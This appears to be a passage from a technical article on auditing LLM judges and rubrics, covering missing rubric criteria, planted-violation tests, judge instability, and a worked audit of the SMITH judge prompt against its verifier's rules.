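Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, applied RIFT's definitions to HealthBench Professional, which has 525 medical conversations and 1,135 criteria written by physicians. GPT-5.4 reported missing criteria in 97.7% of the conversations.

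The rate was lower on MentalHealthBench, which has 1,215 conversations and 5,262 criteria. GLM-5.3 Flash reported missing criteria in 64.0% of the conversations. Qwen3.8 27B also labelled a sample of 200 conversations. GLM flagged 65.5% of the sample, Qwen flagged 60.0%, and both flagged the same 49.0%, so their labels differed on 55 conversations.

Rubric length may explain much of the difference between the benchmarks. HealthBench Professional has about 2.2 criteria per conversation and MentalHealthBench about 4.3. Suppose a doctor asks for an antibiotic for a pregnant patient who is allergic to penicillin, with the dose and a note for the patient's file. A rubric with two criteria might require a drug that is safe in pregnancy and is not a penicillin, but have no criterion for the dose or the note.

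Whether that is a defect depends on how the rubric is used. Two well-chosen criteria may be enough to rank models on a benchmark, but training a policy on them would not reward it for getting the dose right. A label that applies to nearly every rubric also does little to help a team decide which to repair first. No physician checked the labels, and Dixit and Hosseini warn that the rates vary considerably between judges.

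A rubric can also mention a requirement without enforcing it. About a quarter of the criteria in HealthBench Professional ask for "at least one of the following", so an answer that meets one item on the list gets full credit. Dixit and Hosseini examined 219 of these criteria and found 52 where the answer met exactly one item. When they scored each item separately, scores on the affected conversations fell by 8.2 to 15.9 points, depending on the models. The lower scores are fair if the answer needed every item, but not if any one item was enough. In a later test with six models, splitting all the "at least one" criteria into separate items lowered the scores but left the ranking unchanged.

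### Whether models can supply the missing criteria

In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) tested how many of an expert's criteria a model could produce without seeing them. They used due-diligence tasks, in which a lawyer reviews documents for risks before a deal. The tasks came from Harvey LAB, a public benchmark that supplies documents and an expert's rubric for each. One asks for a memo about a vendor, based on eight documents. The expert wrote 73 criteria for the memo, including that the executive summary give the total contract value of $43.2 million.

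GPT-5.6 Sol read the instructions and documents and proposed criteria in five ways. It wrote some freely and derived others from contract provisions, from names and other entities it followed across documents, and from stated facts. It also rewrote earlier proposals to restore figures and other details. This produced 336 to 478 candidates per task, which on average covered 87.6% of the expert's criteria.

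Adding new search methods raised coverage more than generating more candidates did. In separate tests, each new way of searching the documents raised coverage by 6 to 10 percentage points, while generating more candidates with the existing methods raised it by at most 1.5.

A rubric with 400 criteria is too long for most uses, so Karkehabadi and colleagues ranked the candidates by their average similarity to their five nearest neighbours and kept the top ones. This ranking favours requirements that the model proposed repeatedly. For comparison, they also used the expert's rubric to select candidates from the same pool, each time picking the one that covered the most of the expert's remaining criteria.

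| Candidates kept | Coverage, chosen without the expert's rubric | Coverage, chosen with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.077 | 0.445 |
| 30 | 0.243 | 0.816 |
| 60 | 0.349 | 0.876 |
| 200 | 0.722 | 0.876 |

Karkehabadi and colleagues conclude that selection is the main bottleneck. The table shows that this ranking method is poor, but a better one might close much of the gap. The method gives high scores to a candidate with many near-copies and to the copies themselves, so the top of the list tends to contain near-duplicates. The researchers also had a language model prune the pool in two ways, and both discarded useful criteria.

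The paper's baseline suggests that selection need not be so hard. A rubric that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in a single call covered 78.2% of the expert's criteria, averaged over three kinds of task. That is more than twice the coverage of the top 60 candidates and slightly more than that of the top 200. A team that needed a usable rubric would have done better with the single-call one, unless it was much longer than 200 criteria.

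All these figures come from four held-out tasks with 248 expert criteria in total. GPT-5.6 Sol also matched candidates to the expert's criteria, and nobody checked its matches against human judgements. It compared each expert criterion with up to six candidates, and one match was enough to count the criterion as covered. If it wrongly accepted one unrelated candidate in twenty, independently, about 26% of the criteria the pool had missed would be counted as covered. On one of the development tasks, coverage was 0.763 under a stricter test that required the specific details.

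Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), in *Learning to Judge*, studied shorter, more general rubrics in a project called GER-Eval. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, wrote rubrics for four datasets that already had human criteria. They usually produced five to seven criteria, such as coherence and engagement. When the models saw only a task description, on average 91% of their criteria matched a human one for casual dialogue, 87% for replies to instructions, 73% for biomedical summaries and 61% for news summaries.

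These are measures of precision, so they do not show how many human criteria the models left out. The human graders assessed the news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. A model that proposed only fluency would have a match rate of 100% despite missing the other three.

Siro and colleagues also found that judges can apply a criterion inconsistently even when it is written down. Several models barely agreed when they scored biomedical summaries on criteria such as accuracy, but they agreed well on most of the criteria for dialogue.

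### Criteria that people discover while grading

People may be unable to write a complete rubric in advance, even for a task they know well. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool that helps people write criteria and asks them to grade sample outputs. The paper identified a pattern called criteria drift, in which people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out their criteria. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen.

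For example, a manager at the support company might write criteria for tone and helpfulness, then read a reply that politely blames the customer for a product fault. She had not thought to rule this out, so she adds a criterion against blaming customers. She may also have to regrade the replies she already approved.

Criteria drift implies that rubrics written before anyone has seen outputs should have more gaps than rubrics written afterwards. RIFT's data allow a rough check, because two of its three machine-written collections drew their criteria from observed failures or from comparisons of better and worse responses. Missing criteria were somewhat less common in the machine-written rubrics, as expected, but the difference could be chance, and the collections differ in who wrote them and in their tasks. A better test would have the same people write a rubric before and after grading 50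 outputs, and have others look for gaps in both versions.

### Rules that code already enforces

A judge's prompt can lack a requirement because nobody thought of it, or because the prompt's writer did not copy over a rule that the team's own code enforces. The first kind of gap is hard to measure because there is no complete list of what a good output needs. Karkehabadi and colleagues used experts' rubrics as their standard, but RIFT found that human-written rubrics often have gaps too.

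A verifier's rules, by contrast, are finite and already written in code. The SMITH team's rule about function names, for example, was in its verifier. The support company's verifier has two rules, and anyone who reads the program can list both and look for them in the judge's prompt. Nobody has to guess at the rules or choose the most important 60 from a pool of 400. The coverage of 0.349 in the due-diligence study is therefore weak evidence of how completely a team could list its own hard constraints.

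A model could not infer an arbitrary word limit from customers' messages, so asking it to propose criteria from them would be a poor way to find such rules. If it could read the verifier's code, it would only have to translate the rules into plain English.

None of these studies measures how often teams leave enforced rules out of their judges' prompts. Qi and colleagues, like Dixit and Hosseini, compared rubrics with users' requests, not with verifiers. OpenAI's audit of programming problems comes closest, but it examined the instructions for writing the code, not a judge's prompt. A direct survey would take fairly little work. Researchers could collect projects that publish both a verifier and a judge prompt, list each verifier's hard constraints, and count how many appear in the prompt.

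## How to check that every enforced rule is in the grading prompt

A team that controls both the verifier and the judge's prompt can compare them line by line to see which rules the prompt states. To find out whether the judge applies those rules, the team also has to have it score outputs that break them. A full check takes five steps: listing the rules the verifier enforces, matching them to the prompt, having the judge score outputs with deliberately added violations, having it score some of the outputs the verifier rejected, and repeating the check whenever the code, the prompt or the judge changes.

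### Listing the rules that the code enforces

The list should cover every path in the code that rejects an output, gives it zero or stops processing it. Some of these paths may be outside the verifier. For example, a parser may discard a reply it cannot parse, or the mailing software may block one with an unfilled placeholder such as "{name}". Searching the code for exceptions, early exits and scores set to zero will find most of these paths. The log of rejected outputs is also useful, because a rejection that fits no rule on the list points to a missing rule.

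The team then restates each path as a sentence that someone could check against a single output. Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026) set a similar standard for AI test plans in *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*. They split each broad requirement into acceptance criteria that a reader can answer with yes, no or "cannot be determined". For a chatbot that advises people during a measles outbreak, "do not increase transmission risk" is too broad to check, so one of the criteria they derive from it is that the chatbot must ask about a patient's vaccination status when that status is unknown.

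The sentence should state exact values, such as "at most 100 words" rather than "not too long". The list should also record the penalty for each violation, because code often treats faults differently, for example by ending the run for one and deducting half a point for another.

### Matching each rule to the prompt

Suppose people at the support company have spent a year adding rules to the code and lines to the judge's prompt, and nobody has compared the two. The list now has five rules.

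| Rule in the code | Closest line in the judge's prompt | Status |
|---|---|---|
| At most 100 words | "Replies should be fairly short." | Vague |
| Contains the customer's ticket number | None | Absent |
| No unfilled placeholders | "Deduct 1 point for an unfilled placeholder." | Underpriced |
| No links to other companies' websites | "Reward links to useful resources." | Contradicted |
| Written in the customer's language | "Give 0 to a reply in the wrong language." | Stated |

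The prompt states two of the five rules, so its coverage is 40%, but only the language rule has the right penalty. The contradicted rule is the most urgent to fix, because the judge may score a reply higher for breaking it. Adding a line against outside links would give the judge two conflicting instructions, so the company also has to change the old line, perhaps to "Reward links to useful pages on our own website."

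A simple percentage treats all rules as equally important. Hollek and colleagues have domain experts weight each criterion by the consequences of getting it wrong, then measure coverage as the weighted share of criteria that a test exercises. The same weighting works for grading prompts. Suppose the company gives the ticket number and the links a weight of 5 each, placeholders and language 2 each, and the word limit 1. The two rules stated in the prompt, placeholders and language, then account for 4 of 15 points, or 27%.

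The team can automate part of the matching by running any example outputs in the judge's prompt through the verifier. If an example presented as a 9 out of 10 fails, the prompt and the code disagree.

### Evidence from requirements traceability

Engineers have long done this kind of matching, which they call requirements traceability. They record which requirement each specification, piece of code or test is meant to satisfy, so that someone can follow the link in either direction. Tracing the rules to the prompt reveals any that the prompt omits, while tracing the prompt back to the rules reveals lines that no rule supports, such as the one rewarding outside links, which one rule forbids.

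Niu, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe in *TVR* how such records go wrong in the car industry. Someone changes a requirement and nobody updates the specification derived from it, or an engineer links a requirement to the wrong specification. Their industrial partner spends several weeks a year checking the links by hand.

One study tested whether language models could do this checking. Each of its 2,132 pairs links a requirement about a vehicle's fault codes to the specification that is supposed to implement it, and 204 of the links were invalid. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the study.

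| Method | Accuracy | Invalid links caught (of 204) | Valid links wrongly flagged (of 1,928) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting every link | 90.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 2, no examples | 90.6% | 5 | 2 |
| Mistral Large, no examples | 10.2% | 204 | 1,914 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no examples | 79.6% | 91 | 323 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 16 fixed examples | 97.5% | 179 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 6 retrieved examples | 98.9% | 190 | 10 |

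Niu and colleagues tested 13 models without examples. Claude 2 had the highest accuracy but was nearly useless because it accepted almost everything. A team that uses a model to check whether its prompt contains every rule should therefore count how many known gaps the model finds. The team can create some gaps by deleting a few lines from a copy of the prompt.

The best method finds the three valid and three invalid pairs most similar to the pair being checked and shows them to the model with their labels. It depends on labelled pairs from the same project. When the examples came only from requirements phrased in other ways, the method caught about 75% of invalid links, compared with 93% otherwise. All these models are old, and current ones probably need less help.

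Niu and colleagues also used the method to look for missing links. It proposed 502, of which 429 were correct. In all 73 errors, a message appeared in both texts, but the requirement mentioned it only as a condition for running the check. A model could make the same mistake with the support prompt, because "links" appears in both the rule and the prompt even though the prompt rewards what the rule forbids.

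A person can match fifty rules to the grading prompt in an afternoon. For longer lists, a model can quote the line of the prompt that covers each rule, and the team can then check the quotations, which takes much less time than searching the prompt for every rule.

### Planting one violation per rule

To check whether the judge obeys a line, which matching texts cannot show, the team can borrow from mutation testing, a technique programmers have used since the 1970s to check how good their tests are. A tool makes a small change to a working program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and runs the tests on the altered version, called a mutant. If any test fails, the tests have caught the mutant. If they all pass, the mutant has survived, and the programmer has found something the tests do not check.

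For a judge, the mutants are good outputs with one rule broken, and a surviving mutant is one that still gets a good score. Programmers sometimes waste time on equivalent mutants, which don't change what the program does. A team with a verifier can avoid this problem by using it to check that the original passes and the mutant fails only the intended rule. For example, shortening a reply to remove its ticket number could also cut the customer's name, and then the judge might mark it down for rudeness rather than for the missing number.

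The company could use the two-by-two design, with 50 good replies for each rule and a copy of each edited to break that rule. Scoring both versions with and without the rule's line in the grading prompt takes 200 judge calls per rule, or 1,000 for all five.

A small deduction does not enforce a hard constraint. The team should therefore choose a maximum score for damaged replies beforehand, such as 2 out of 10, and count every damaged reply that scores higher as a miss.

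Even a perfect result leaves some doubt. If the judge misses a fraction p of such violations, and the pairs are independent, the probability of seeing no misses in n pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest miss rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 50 pairs this is 5.8%. Dividing 3 by the number of pairs gives nearly the same answer, 6%.

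| Pairs tested | Misses | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| 50 | 1 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

Fifty pairs are enough to find a line that the judge ignores, but too few to show that the judge rarely misses violations. With many rules, some will also show no misses by luck. If a judge missed 5.8% of violations of each of 20 rules, about one rule would show no misses in 50 pairs.

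The bound applies only to violations like the planted ones. A test that deletes the ticket number from 50 replies gives only weak evidence about how the judge treats replies with a wrong number, and a policy in training may produce faults that nobody thought to plant. Using several kinds of edit per rule helps cover more violations.

### Separating a caught violation from noise

Judges also sometimes change their verdicts when they are sent the same request twice. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three inexpensive judges this way and found that the verdict changed in 13.8% of cases for GPT-5.6 Luna, 12.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Most of the criteria used graded scales, and yes-or-no verdicts were steadier. Luna changed about 5% of its verdicts on a chemistry exam with yes-or-no criteria, compared with 16% on the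 graded tests. A team should score its undamaged outputs twice and compare the results, because its own judge and prompt may be more or less stable than these.

Planting faults is a better check than asking another model whether the first judge was right, because the team knows the right answer for a fault it made. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. In each of seven tests, they took the 12 wrong answers that Jev was most confident of and looked at how the three LLM judges had graded the same items. The LLM judges gave Jev's wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Some of these answers may be defensible, since the human raters had often disagreed about the same items, but agreement between judges is still weak evidence that either is correct.

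### Scoring outputs that the verifier rejected

Planted violations tend to be more clear-cut than real ones. A real reply may run slightly over its word limit, at 104 words, or give the order number where the ticket number should be. The verifier's rejected outputs are a ready source of real violations, but many systems stop processing an output at its first failure, so these outputs never reach the judge. This probably happened in the failed SMITH run.

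The remedy is to have the judge score a sample of rejected outputs without using those scores in the reward. Each week, the company might take 20 replies rejected under each rule and count how many score at least as high as the median accepted reply. Suppose 14 of the 20 replies without a ticket number score that high, but only one of the 20 replies in the wrong language does. The judge is evidently not penalising missing ticket numbers, so the company should check the prompt's line about them first.

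Someone should also read the high-scoring outputs that the verifier rejected, because the verifier is sometimes wrong, as when it rejects a ticket number with a space in the middle. Comparing the two graders this way tests both.

Tam and colleagues recommend an alarm when the verifier rejects more than 10% of outputs at its first check. This alarm is a sensible addition, but it monitors the policy rather than the judge. Planted violations and saved rejections from earlier steps can test the judge even when the policy currently makes no such mistakes.

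### Repeating the check

A change to the code, the prompt or the judge can invalidate the check. Probably the most common case is that someone raises the word limit from 100 to 120 in the verifier and forgets to update the prompt. The company can prevent this by keeping all its rules in one file, which gives each rule a name, a sentence stating it and any numerical limit. A program builds the judge's prompt from that file, and the verifier reads its limits from the same place. An automatic test can then check that every reason for rejection in the code is also in the file.

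Changing the judge is riskier than it looks, even when the new model costs more. Rao and Callison-Burch replaced each of their three judges with a more expensive model from the same company and compared accuracy on nine tests. Of the 27 comparisons, 14 favoured the expensive model, 11 favoured the cheap one and two were equal. Only two differences remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons, both of them gains on the same set of learners' essays. (Two of the three expensive models were older than the cheap ones.)

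A judge can also change even if nobody at the company changes anything. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that most of the model names they used did not specify a fixed version, so the same request may get a different verdict later. Teams should request a fixed version if the provider offers one, and otherwise rerun a small set of planted violations on a schedule.

Switching between grading one criterion per request and grading the whole rubric in one request also calls for a new check. For the three judges in the same study, the switch altered 12% to 24% of verdicts, more than a rerun did, although average accuracy barely changed.

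### An audit of SMITH's published prompt

Tam and colleagues print version 5.0 of SMITH's judge prompt and describe the rules that the code enforces, so an outsider can carry out the first two steps on a real system. The penalties below are from the final system, where a tool that breaks the format rules loses a reward of 0.5 but continues to the later stages, unlike in the failed run.

| What the code requires | Cost of a violation | What the judge's prompt contains | Status |
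|---|---|---|---|
| A response from which the program can extract a function and a schema | All rewards are zero | The lowest scores for missing code or a missing schema | Stated |
| Code without syntax errors | The judge's reward becomes −0.5 | A correctness score of 0 | Stated |
| Exactly one block of Python and one of JSON | No format reward | Nothing | Absent |
| The same function name in the schema and the code | No format reward, judge's score halved | An alignment score of 0 if the schema describes "a completely different function" | Vague |
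| The same parameters in the schema and the code | No format reward, judge's score halved | An alignment score of 1 out of 5 if names or types conflict | Underpriced |
| A function named `solve` | No format reward | A clarity score of 2 out of 5 for generic names, with `solve` as an example | Contradicted |
| A single parameter named `question` | No format reward | A clarity score of 1 out of 5 if all the input is one opaque string | Contradicted |

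Version 5.0 lacks the fixes the team describes for the schema-name rule, including the explicit check and Examples D and E. Its step for comparing the schema with the code covers parameter names, types and descriptions, but not the function's name. A judge might reasonably decide that a schema with the wrong name describes "a completely different function", or that it describes the right function badly.

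The grading prompt gives too little weight to the rule about parameters because only the overall quality score enters the reward. The prompt limits overall quality to one point above code correctness, but sets no similar limit based on alignment. A tool with mismatched parameters can therefore score 1 for alignment and still get 4 overall, and its reward falls only because the program later halves it.

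The contradictions are clearest in the prompt's own examples. Example A counts the 1s in a number's binary form with a function called `count_one_bits`, which has one parameter, `n`. The tool breaks both naming rules, yet the prompt presents it as a good tool with an overall score of 4 out of 5. Examples B and C also break both rules. Running the three examples through the verifier would have shown the conflict in seconds.

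A tool that follows the rules looks most like Example C, which gets only 2 overall. If the judge graded by analogy, it could give a compliant tool 0.4 and a tool like Example A 0.8. It might score a compliant tool with a better schema higher, since Example C also loses marks for a vague description and fragile parsing.

How much harm this could do in training depends on what the policy writes. If all eight tools in a group are named `solve` and take a single `question`, they all lose the same marks, so the loss cancels out within the group. In a mixed group, the judge would favour the tools that break the rules. The format reward would favour the tools that follow them, and it is larger than the gap of 0.4 in the judge's scores. But the two rewards enter training separately, so we can't tell from the raw numbers which would have more influence.

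The paper seems to combine details from several versions, so this audit does not prove that the final system had a fault. The failed tool in the appendix has a schema for `find_lcm`, a name that would break the `solve` rule even if the code contained a matching function. The instructions to the policy require a function called `solve`, but they also ask for names made of a verb and a noun, and for several small parameters instead of one. The formula for the judge's reward in the main text still halves the score for any mismatch, although the repair was supposed to give zero when the function was missing. Perhaps the `solve` rule and version 5.0 of the prompt were never used together. Only Tam and colleagues could check this, using their code.

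### Rules that can stay in code alone

Some rules are better left to the verifier than added to the grading prompt. The audit is still complete if the team records each of these decisions and counts the judge's score only when the output passes the verifier.

Word limits are good candidates for checking with a program, because a program counts exactly and judges often estimate. A program can also check SMITH's rule that the schema must name an existing function. If the judge needs such a fact to grade something else, the program can add it to the judge's prompt, for example as "This reply has 96 words".

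The judge also cannot enforce a rule if it doesn't receive the evidence. SMITH's judge receives the function and the schema after the program has extracted them, so it can't check whether the response contained a second block of code. Adding a rule about this to its prompt would achieve nothing. It also can't check whether a tool answers the test questions correctly, and its prompt sensibly tells it not to try to simulate running the code. Allowing "cannot be determined" as an answer, as Hollek and colleagues do, helps to identify such rules. If the judge gives that answer for most outputs, the rule should be checked in code or the judge needs more information.

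A third possible reason is length, since a judge with too many rules to consider might apply each of them less well. The evidence for this is weak, at least for short rubrics. Rao and Callison-Burch had their three judges grade the same outputs in two ways, with one criterion per request and with the whole rubric in a single request. The rubrics in the nine tests averaged between two and ten criteria. In 16 of the 27 comparisons the two methods were within about five points of each other in accuracy, and in seven the data could not settle the matter. The remaining four showed a clear difference:

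| Judge | Test | Criteria | Change in accuracy with the whole rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Learners' essays | 6 | +5.9 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Learners' essays | 6 | +6.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Long answers to questions | 3 | −5.3 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Assistants' replies | 4 | −4.5 points |

The losses came from rubrics with three and four criteria. If longer rubrics made judging worse, the losses should have come from the longest ones. The test with ten criteria showed no clear change for any judge, though it contained only 25 dialogues. Both gains remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but Gemini's loss did not, and Luna's did in only one of two statistical tests.

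In earlier comparisons, Dev and colleagues found that judges agreed better with experts when one prompt contained the whole rubric, but Su and colleagues found that separate verdicts caught far more violations than a single overall verdict. The judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's whole-rubric test still returned a verdict on each criterion, which may explain why they lost so little. For a team with a few missing rules, a single request that asks for a separate verdict on each rule seems a good choice. It is also cheaper, since one request per criterion cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much.

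None of this covers rubrics with 50 or 100 criteria, such as the 73 that a legal expert wrote for one due-diligence memo. A team with that many rules should have the judge score ordinary outputs that people have already graded, once with the old prompt and again with the new lines added. If agreement with the human grades falls, the team should start by removing the rules that code can check from the prompt.

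The number of labels a judge can choose from may matter more than the number of rules. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B on grading short answers to science questions with two, three or five labels. Accuracy was 76% with two labels and 57% with five. Guessing correctly is harder with five labels, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also fell, from 0.51 to 0.34. The extra labels were distinctions such as "contradictory" and "irrelevant", not finer points on a scale, so the result may not carry over exactly to scores from 1 to 5. Still, it suggests writing a hard constraint as a yes-or-no question, which suits a rule that is either met or broken.

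Rules that stay in code still need to be checked for contradictions with the grading prompt. If the company has the verifier enforce its ban on outside links but keeps the line that rewards useful resources, the policy will learn to add links even with gating, and some will lead to other companies' websites.
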